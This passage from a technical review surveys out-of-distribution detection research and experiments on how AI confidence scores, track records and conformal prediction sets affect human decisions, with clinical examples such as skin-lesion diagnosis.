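Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* that scores on conventional benchmarks have levelled off near the maximum, which makes recent methods hard to compare. They built three harder benchmarks for detectors based on CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. The new benchmarks were difficult for the detectors to varying degrees, and no detector was consistently the best.

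Pretraining helps detect OOD inputs. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simple classifier built on the features of DINOv2, a foundation model trained without labels, beat a conventionally trained network on every group of these inputs. But pretraining also makes it less clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes how benchmarks usually fix the familiar and OOD data before the test. A model pretrained on a vast collection of images may already have been trained on examples of the classes that the benchmark counts as new.

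Researchers have also extended the difficulty and scope of the tests. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a group of "extreme" OOD inputs to the near and far ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), which deals with systems that locate objects in a scene, criticises an earlier benchmark for counting every object found in an OOD picture as an error, whether or not the picture contained an unfamiliar object. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing with nine kinds of fault. The best detector for changes in the craft's dynamics was slow to raise the alarm, a delay that tests on single images can't measure.

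*OODBench* (2026) tests models instead of detectors. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 93% accurate on familiar images but 58% and 42% accurate on two sets of OOD images. So people overseeing general-purpose models of that generation needed warnings about unfamiliar inputs as much as people overseeing small classifiers did.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang and colleagues (2022) examined whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs. In their setting, the developer has only familiar examples, but the system in use receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if, with enough familiar examples, some method gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error in every situation the developer considers possible.

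If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, some inputs could come from either. The best decision for such an input depends on how common unfamiliar cases are among inputs like it, which the detector can't learn from familiar examples. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can fail even without overlap when the developer chooses the detector from a limited family of rules. A follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that in one setting without overlap, learning can succeed only if the family includes every possible rule, except perhaps the rule that flags everything.

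*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved one of Fang's conjectures. It showed that when inputs are continuous measurements, a lack of overlap isn't enough, even if the developer can use any rule and the number of examples has no fixed limit.

Suppose each photograph is a single number and the training examples are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The gap between 1.2 and 1.5 might contain more familiar inputs or only unfamiliar ones. The examples fit both possibilities, so any rule for classifying inputs in the gap would be wrong under one of them. More examples would make the gaps smaller but would not eliminate them.

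Learning is possible if the developer can assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some fixed distance apart. Every input within that distance of a training example must then be familiar. The detector accepts those inputs and flags the rest, and with more examples the accepted region covers nearly all familiar inputs. Nearest-neighbour detectors work in a similar way. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without such a gap if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can know in advance how many examples are enough.

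A developer can't confirm the gap from familiar examples alone. It probably exists between moles and bedsheets but may not between melanoma and a rare disease that resembles it. That would fit the weaker benchmark results for near inputs. The proofs concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but a clinic can't assume that data on the next new disease will have those properties.

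### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence and energy scores reflect how well an input fits the known labels, and distance scores reflect how unusual its features are. A classifier of cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane that has one of those features as a cat or a dog, although the aeroplane looks like neither.

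Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%. Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the right label uncertain. Detectors based on the network's outputs distinguished these photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

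To test how much information the features contain, they also trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would need the OOD images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two. On a difficult collection of near-OOD images, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest foundation model they tried. Choosing only the most informative features for a given OOD collection improved the Mahalanobis detector by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one collection were poor for others.

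The argument also applies to epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble's disagreement would disappear with unlimited familiar data, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection based on a Laplace approximation got worse as the training data grew.

Developers can train a classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs, either by adding an "anything else" class or by teaching it to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues found that the extra class worked only for inputs similar to those examples. A network trained with cups as the unfamiliar examples flagged bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice. Teaching a network to be uncertain improved detection on most of the new classes tested, but it reduced accuracy under changed conditions by over 10%. In a clinic with a new scanner, that loss of accuracy might do more harm than failing to flag some unfamiliar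 inputs.

Li and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong as a practical verdict. A detector that scores 96% on far inputs is useful even if its method is indirect, and a clinic that mainly wants to catch irrelevant pictures could use it after testing it. The criticism is stronger for unseen diseases, where the classifier may never have learned the features that matter.

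### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect OOD detector. A person checking predictions wants to find the wrong ones, but a classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one. In 54 tests with different images and networks, they simulated a detector that flagged every OOD image and no familiar ones. Even when all the OOD images belonged to new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. When the OOD images came from changed conditions instead, it missed more errors and also flagged many correct predictions.

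These test sets contained many OOD images, so the problem would be worse in an ordinary clinic, where they are rarer. Take the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and suppose the classifier gets 7.4% of familiar inputs wrong, as the best skin-lesion method did in the study by Koole and colleagues. It would make about 733 errors on familiar inputs, plus another 100 on the OOD inputs if they all belong to new classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch only those 100, or 12% of all the errors.

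Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge detectors by the errors they catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly calls the detection of distribution shift a "surrogate task" for the stated purpose of finding wrong predictions. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on both tasks, the rankings differed. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) finds OOD methods poorly suited to catching errors, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies with the same result.

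Measures of unfamiliarity can still add information that the confidence score lacks. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence barely responds to changes in the features that don't affect the predicted probabilities. Many OOD detectors measure how well an input fits the separation between classes, which confidence already reflects, so combining them with the confidence score adds little. Shin and Kim instead measure whether the part of the features that confidence largely misses is typical of the predicted class. Their method matched or improved the detection of errors in 382 of 385 tests across five networks, with the largest gains on natural changes in the images. They chose all its settings using only familiar data, so it didn't require knowing the shift in advance.

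The case for detecting errors is strongest when a person only has to decide whether to accept a prediction. A doctor choosing between retaking the photograph, consulting a specialist and weighing the odds also needs to know what is wrong. Neither error scores nor most OOD scores provide this information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that common detectors separated familiar from OOD images well, but gave heavily overlapping scores to different types of OOD image. A high score could therefore mean a new disease or a spoiled photograph, and the doctor would have to look at the image to find out which.

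## Experiments that show people confidence scores, ranges and track records

A calibrated percentage or a good detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful only if it changes what a person decides. Researchers test this by showing some participants an AI's prediction alone and others the same prediction with an uncertainty signal. Most of the tasks need no special training. In one, participants guess from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

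### How researchers score decisions

Confidence scores, ranges and track records can change how much people trust a system, how often they follow it, and how good their decisions are. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires, but they have to measure the other two effects from people's decisions. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither measure shows whether the advice people followed was correct.

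Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-way choices. A participant who follows every prediction scores 80%, accepting all 20 errors. Another who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong predictions and 10 of the 80 right ones also scores 80%. Because accuracy doesn't distinguish these two cases, researchers report over-reliance (following wrong predictions) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) separately.

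In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice, which allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. A drawback of asking for a first answer is that people who have committed to one may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away.

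### Costs, chance and the ideal user

Judging decisions by accuracy can favor the wrong ones when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a classifier correctly gives each of 100 patients a 10% probability of melanoma. A doctor who sends them all home is right 90 times but misses 10 melanomas. A doctor who biopsies them all is right only 10 times and performs 90 unnecessary biopsies. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies, the first doctor's errors are as bad as 200 unnecessary biopsies, so the second doctor made better decisions despite being less accurate.

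Accuracy is also a misleading measure when outcomes are partly random. If a calibrated forecast gives one of two outcomes a 70% probability in every case, and nobody knows anything more, no one can expect to be right more than 70% of the time. A participant who scores 68% has used the forecast almost perfectly, but a careless one may score higher by luck.

A fairer comparison is with an ideal user, who sees the same information, knows how often each display proves right, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The difference between the ideal user's scores with and without a signal is the most the signal could be worth. Researchers can see how much of that value real participants obtain.

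When an AI chooses between two answers, its confidence in the chosen one is always at least 50%. If that confidence is calibrated and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone with no other information should follow every prediction, whatever the score. The score can therefore improve only the decisions of people who have some evidence of their own.

The experiments on uncertainty signals described here measure decisions but not their consequences, and better decisions may not lead to better outcomes. People may also ignore good advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

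### Why calibrated trust did not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the income experiment mentioned earlier, in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI. They recruited 72 people online and assigned nine to each of eight conditions. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched how often the AI was right.

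People who saw the confidence scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. But their decisions did not become more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports that in one of the comparisons, people alone were right 65% of the time, the AI 75%, and people assisted by the AI 73%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants lacked knowledge that could make up for the AI's errors. To see why this matters, take someone who is right on 70% of two-way choices and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. If this person disagrees with a prediction that has 60% confidence, the probability that the AI is right is

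0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 39%

so the person should overrule it. At 90% confidence, the same calculation gives 79%, and the person should give way. The confidence score shows when to do which.

Now suppose the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person, who is right on only 55% of those where the AI's confidence is 60%. The AI is then right in 55% of their disagreements on these cases, so the person should follow it there too, and the score no longer changes what the person should do.

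The participants were probably in this position. They saw the same attributes as the AI, along with income statistics from its training data. The researchers also built a version of the AI that ignored marital status, and told participants that they had this extra information. But leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so participants could add little even with this advantage.

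### Experiments in which people gained

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal and colleagues, used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, to make it easier for people to contribute. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In every AI-assisted condition, people and the AI together did better than either alone.

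Some participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the prediction. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they tended to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. An adaptive version, which also explained the second most likely answer when confidence was low, did no better. Because the comparison group also saw the confidence score, the experiment doesn't show how much the score helped.

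In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) assigned 445 people to predict incomes, credit risks or students' results with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with an AI prediction and a display of its uncertainty. The prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics. The uncertainty display added about 0.27 more, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). It also made people's confidence in their own answers match their accuracy more closely.

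The gain probably overstates what a working system could achieve. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of each case by making 100 slightly altered copies and recording how the AI's probabilities varied. They checked the quality of the estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone. Marusich and colleagues write that this approach would be "reckless and naive" without the answers. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from very good estimates, but a clinic might not have estimates that good.

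Few participants made full use of even these estimates. Every task was a choice between two options, so anyone could have matched the AI's accuracy by following every prediction. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display did better than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that AI advice improved people's accuracy much more when its confidence labels were correct. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When the label matched the advice (high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the last. When the label was reversed,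 it rose by only 2 points.

The researchers call the matching labels calibrated, but they had to know the answers to assign them. Ordinary calibration is weaker, since a calibrated system can still be confidently wrong in an individual case. Every participant saw the same advice and label for a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

Mismatched labels caused both kinds of error. People were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence, and far more likely to reject right advice when it expressed low confidence. The researchers' measure of this second error, which is above 1 when people reject right advice more often than they accept it, was 0.53 with high confidence and about 6 with low confidence. Participants barely noticed the difference in quality. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice's usefulness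 2.21 when the labels matched and 2.09 when they didn't.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites research suggesting that confidence scores help people rely on AI appropriately only if the scores are well calibrated. Developers who display uncorrected scores may therefore lead people to rely on AI too much or too little.

### Comparing people with a simple rule

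*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing people with an ideal user. The researchers gave university students ten difficult visual puzzles and an AI that was right on six of them. One group of 20 saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The researchers then applied a simple rule to this group's results, accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the second and otherwise keeping the student's.

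| | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Students who saw the probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Simple rule | 69.5% | 95.0% | 31.2% |

The rule differed from the students only on puzzles where the AI rated one answer clearly more likely than the others. The students therefore lost accuracy mainly by overruling predictions that they should have accepted. The probabilities were useful for deciding when to follow the AI, but the students gained almost nothing from them. The researchers applied the rule to results they already had, so it might do less well with new participants.

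Students who saw other kinds of support, including the prediction alone, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences were not significant. Each group had only 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

On LSAT questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities were 47.0% accurate, and people who saw only its prediction were 48.5% accurate. The AI, ChatGPT-5, often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, so the probabilities were a poor guide to its errors. Explanations written by the AI raised people's accuracy to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. People who saw expert explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues were only 55.5% accurate. The earlier finding that explanations add nothing may therefore not apply to explanations from newer language models, at least for verbal problems.

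Students' trust and confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. On the LSAT questions, students who saw the probability display gave it an average trust rating of 4.00 out of 5, although they were the least accurate of the four groups. In a separate experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence almost unchanged. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

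### What reviews of the experiments add

Meta-analyses have focused on explanations. One by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that adding explanations to a prediction may not generally improve accuracy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that the larger analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference. These results don't settle whether confidence scores help, since scores and explanations provide different information.

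*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classifies showing AI uncertainty as a method with no effect on appropriate reliance, but cites only one study for this. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Doctors might gain more from confidence scores than these participants did, because they often have information that the AI lacks. They might also overrule the AI too often, as the students did.

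### Percentages, frequencies, words and plots

A system can express the same level of confidence as a percentage ("80%"), a frequency ("8 times out of 10") or a word ("high"). Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people disagree about what percentages mean, and some studies treated 75% as high confidence while others treated it as medium. But words are less precise, since "high" could mean 80% or 99%, and a doctor who fears missing a melanoma may need to know which.

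The effects of these formats can't be compared across experiments, because the tasks, AI systems and quality of the estimates also differed. Marusich and colleagues compared formats while keeping everything else the same, in an experiment with 600 people. Some saw a single probability, and others saw the range over which the AI's probability varied. Within each group, half saw a needle on a scale and half saw a plot made of dots, which shows the shape of the distribution in more detail.

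Showing ranges instead of single values made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.60), and neither did showing the ranges with dots instead of a needle (p = 0.69). Neither change improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. The researchers had predicted that both would help. The extra detail may not matter for a two-way choice, since people need to know only which answer is more likely and by how much. The result may not apply to a range around a predicted number, such as 6 to 14 days in hospital, where the upper end could affect how many beds to reserve.

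Format may matter more in medicine. A 2024 study of medical image diagnosis by Cao, Liu and Huang, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that the way a system presents its uncertainty can significantly affect how much people rely on it. More reliance helps only if people follow more of the right advice without also following more of the wrong advice.

People can also prefer a format that doesn't help them. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students rated probabilities clearer than explanations but were not significantly more accurate with them.

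### General warnings and overall accuracy

Some signals describe the whole system rather than individual cases. They are easy to provide but can't show which predictions are wrong. Vicente and Matute tested such signals in three experiments with an imaginary disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, which most people could do well without help. A simulated AI gave 60 recommendations and was wrong on 10, always for the same kind of picture. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

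In the first experiment, each of 175 students heard either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 participants received a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people, including a group that worked without the AI throughout. The table gives error rates on the kind of picture the AI always got wrong.

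| Experiment and group | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy. Students told the error rate did better on average than those told the accuracy, but the difference was not significant. The clearest result was that students told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told nothing, though this difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

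The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. The warned group still made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never used it, so the warning may have had some effect. However, the warned group didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

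Knowing the overall error rate is not enough to identify the errors. In the first experiment, students who had received no accuracy information followed more wrong recommendations than either of the other two groups, even though they estimated the error rate most accurately. At the end of the experiment, they estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, compared with the true figure of 17%. The other groups' estimates were further off.

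### The record on similar cases

A track record can be more specific if it covers only earlier cases that resemble the current one. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared such a record with other signals in an experiment with 272 people. Participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They worked without an AI, with its prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of three signals: its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in the prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

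To build the record, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions about their attributes, and cases that reach the same endpoint form a group. For each new person, the display showed the AI's accuracy on that person's group, such as 82.5%, alongside its overall accuracy.

The table shows accuracy and the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its prediction. An odds figure of 2 means that the ratio of times people followed the advice to times they rejected it was twice as high.

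| What people saw | Accuracy | Following right advice | Following wrong advice with a low signal | Following wrong advice with a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Record on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them follow it more, but they did not make significantly better decisions than people working alone. Only the groups that saw confidence scores or the AI's record on similar people did significantly better than people without an AI, by 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points (about half and two-fifths of a standard deviation). Reported trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups that used the AI.

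Both signals helped people follow right advice, and helped them reject wrong advice when the signal was low. But when the signal was high and the advice was wrong, people who saw either signal were more likely to follow it than people who saw only the prediction. These two effects largely cancelled out, so the overall rate of following wrong advice did not change significantly. Accuracy rose mainly because people accepted more of the right advice.

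*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to argue for showing doctors the AI's record on similar cases, and describes the record as especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong. The experiment's results don't support that claim. In those cases, showing the record increased the odds that doctors followed the wrong advice by a factor of 1.9. Showing the AI's confidence increased them by a factor of 2.8, but the difference was not significant.

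The experiment could not have shown that a track record helps people notice errors the AI makes with high confidence, because the researchers had chosen cases in which confidence and the track record were either both above 80% or both below it. Both were above 80% for four of the AI's eight errors, so both displays were bound to mislead people about those four. To find out whether a track record adds anything to a confidence score, researchers would need cases in which the AI is confident but has often been wrong about similar people.

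## Experiments that show people prediction sets

A person who sees a prediction set must still choose one answer, whatever the set's coverage. Only experiments can show whether people choose better with sets.

### Short sets compared with lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered trial. They recruited 450 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks. Some named everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment. The rest decided what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. Each task had either 10 or 20 possible answers.

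For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers told people with either kind of list how often such lists contain the right answer, but showed them no probabilities. They set the coverage target for the conformal sets to match how often the lists of three contained the right answer on held-out cases.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
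|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels in a set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Sets that contained the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Lists of three that contained it | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| AI's top answer correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy gain, sets over no AI (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy gain, sets over lists of three (standard deviations) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

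All six gains were statistically significant. The researchers departed from their registered plan by replacing one dataset and using a simpler statistical test, but these changes are unlikely to explain the result because the results were consistent across three separate tasks.

The conformal sets were shorter on average than the lists of three, and their length carried information about uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people for follow-up trials, which they had not planned in advance and report without significance tests. In one, a less well-tuned conformal method with the same coverage target produced longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the original sets and 55.4% for lists of three. At any given set length, people did about equally well with both conformal methods. People were most accurate with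 single-label sets, and the less well-tuned method produced fewer of them.

Another follow-up used a weaker image classifier, which was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Compared with the weaker classifier, the stronger one improved people's accuracy much more when they saw conformal sets than when they saw lists of three. A better classifier produces more conformal sets with a single label, whereas a list of three always leaves three options.

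Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from single-label sets, which work like an ordinary prediction marked "confident". No group in the trial saw only one prediction, with a confidence score, so the trial doesn't show that sets are better than a calibrated percentage.

People shown prediction sets were much faster than both other groups on the name task, but the other differences in speed were not significant. On the emotion task, people without AI were the fastest on average.

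People shown prediction sets were more accurate than the AI's top answer on the object task, but less accurate on the other two tasks. On the emotion task, the AI was right 67.2% of the time and people with sets 59.1%. Since about 92% of the sets contained the right emotion, people must have had the right answer in their set but chosen another in about a third of all cases. They chose a label from the set 92% of the time, which matches the coverage they had been told, but they may not have looked beyond the set when the right answer was missing from it. On the object task, sets tended to make people less accurate on categories that the classifier recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets.

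### Longer sets and corrupted images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave 600 people a much larger choice of labels, the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Each person labeled 16 images and could use a search tool to choose any label, whatever the AI had suggested. The first group saw no predictions. The second saw the AI's top answer with its probability, and the third saw the top ten answers with their probabilities. The fourth saw a conformal set with a 95% coverage target, sorted by the AI's confidence but without probabilities.

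Four of each person's 16 images were ordinary, and the researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur or artificial snow or frost. They also grouped the images by how hard they were for the AI and by whether the prediction set was small or large for that level of difficulty. For the hard corrupted images, the smaller sets averaged 30 labels and the larger ones 91.

| Display | People correct, smaller sets | Display contained right answer | People correct, larger sets | Display contained right answer |
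|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | | 52% | |
| One answer | 17% | 0% | 41% | 10% |
| Ten answers | 36% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 90% | 51% | 90% |

On images with the smaller sets, people who saw the sets were almost twice as accurate as people without AI. On images with the larger sets, they did no better than people without AI, who could recognise about half of these images. Showing people one answer lowered their accuracy on these images by 11 percentage points, and showing them ten lowered it by 22. The long sets may have avoided this harm because they usually included the right label, or because people took a list of 91 labels as a reason to rely on their own judgement. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

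The coverage guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, but coverage stayed near 90% on the hard corrupted images chosen for the experiment because the sets grew as the classifier became less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage tended to be around 80% in other selections of corrupted images. It might fall much further on inputs that make a classifier more confident, as unfamiliar surgical instruments did in the medical benchmark described earlier, because the sets would then be short and often leave out the correct label.

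On corrupted images that were easy for the AI, people were right 90% of the time when shown one answer, 86% when shown ten and 80% when shown a prediction set, although every display contained the right answer. On hard ordinary images with an average of 8 labels per set, people were right 74% of the time with sets, 65% with ten answers and 56% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the sets for hard ordinary images averaged about 52 labels, people were right only 53% of the time with sets.

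Across all images, people's accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with one AI answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with prediction sets. Each combination of difficulty and set size included only ten ordinary and ten corrupted images, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between images. The figures for hard corrupted images might therefore be quite different with other images.

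People seemed unaware of which display helped them most. The three groups with AI said they would pay similar amounts to use their display again, averaging between $1.70 and $1.84.

### Why the two trials differ

The trials compared prediction sets with different alternatives. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the sets were the only display that showed how uncertain the AI was about each case. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the sets were the only AI display without probabilities. Someone who sees "dog, 97%" has a clear reason to accept the answer, while someone who sees five breeds without percentages has to compare the breeds.

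How much a prediction set helps also depends on the total number of categories. A person can read through 10 or 20 possible answers without help, but finding the name of an unfamiliar object among 1,000 is much harder. A list of 30 labels can therefore be useful in the second trial, even though it is longer than the full list of options in the first.

Set size is probably the main reason for the different results. Sets averaged fewer than three labels in every task of the first trial, and between about 3 and 91 labels in the second, depending on the image group. Zhang and colleagues had limited the number of images with single-label sets because such sets look much like an ordinary prediction. In the full collection of ordinary images, 56% had a set with at most one label, so everyday users would see short sets more often than the participants did.

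A skin clinic with eight possible diagnoses would resemble the first trial more than the second. Neither trial tested a display that marks the prediction set within a full list of probabilities.

### Sets that help with some groups more than others

Since set size affects accuracy, calibrating each group separately to equalise coverage can have side effects. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people, who identified occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recordings of actors. The researchers grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by gender.

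The table compares sets that use one threshold for everyone with sets that use a separate threshold for each group. The last two columns show how unequally the sets helped different groups. A figure of 1 means the sets raised the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every group, and 1.5 means the factor was 50% higher for the group helped most than for the group helped least.

| Task | Largest gap in average set size, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Inequality of benefit, one threshold | Same, separate thresholds |
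|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage across groups made the benefits of prediction sets more unequal in all three tasks. If the classifier is worse at recognising one group, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add labels to its sets, which makes choosing harder. With a separate threshold for each group, sets raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, although the reduction was not significant.

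Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers equalise set sizes instead of coverage. But with the same classifier, sets for the harder group would then omit the right answer more often. That may be acceptable when people can easily choose a label outside the set, but it is riskier when they rely on the set or must choose from it.

### Requiring people to choose from the set

Some researchers argue that people shouldn't be allowed to choose an answer outside the set. A person then doesn't need to judge when to trust the AI, because the system has already limited the options. Under this rule,

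accuracy = coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the right answer

Lower coverage gives shorter sets, which are easier to choose from, but more of them omit the right answer, and people can't get those cases right. Suppose that, with 99% coverage, people choose correctly from 80% of the sets that contain the right answer. Their accuracy is 0.99 × 0.80 = 79%. If coverage of 94% shortens the sets enough that people choose correctly from 93% of those that contain the right answer, accuracy rises to 87%. If every set has only one label, people have no choice to make and are only as accurate as the classifier. The best coverage depends on how well people choose, so developers have to test it with people.

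*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested prediction sets with 2,751 people and 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Under a strict rule, people had to choose from the set unless it was empty. Under a lenient rule, they could also select "Other" and give a different label. People were more accurate under the strict rule at every competitive coverage level.

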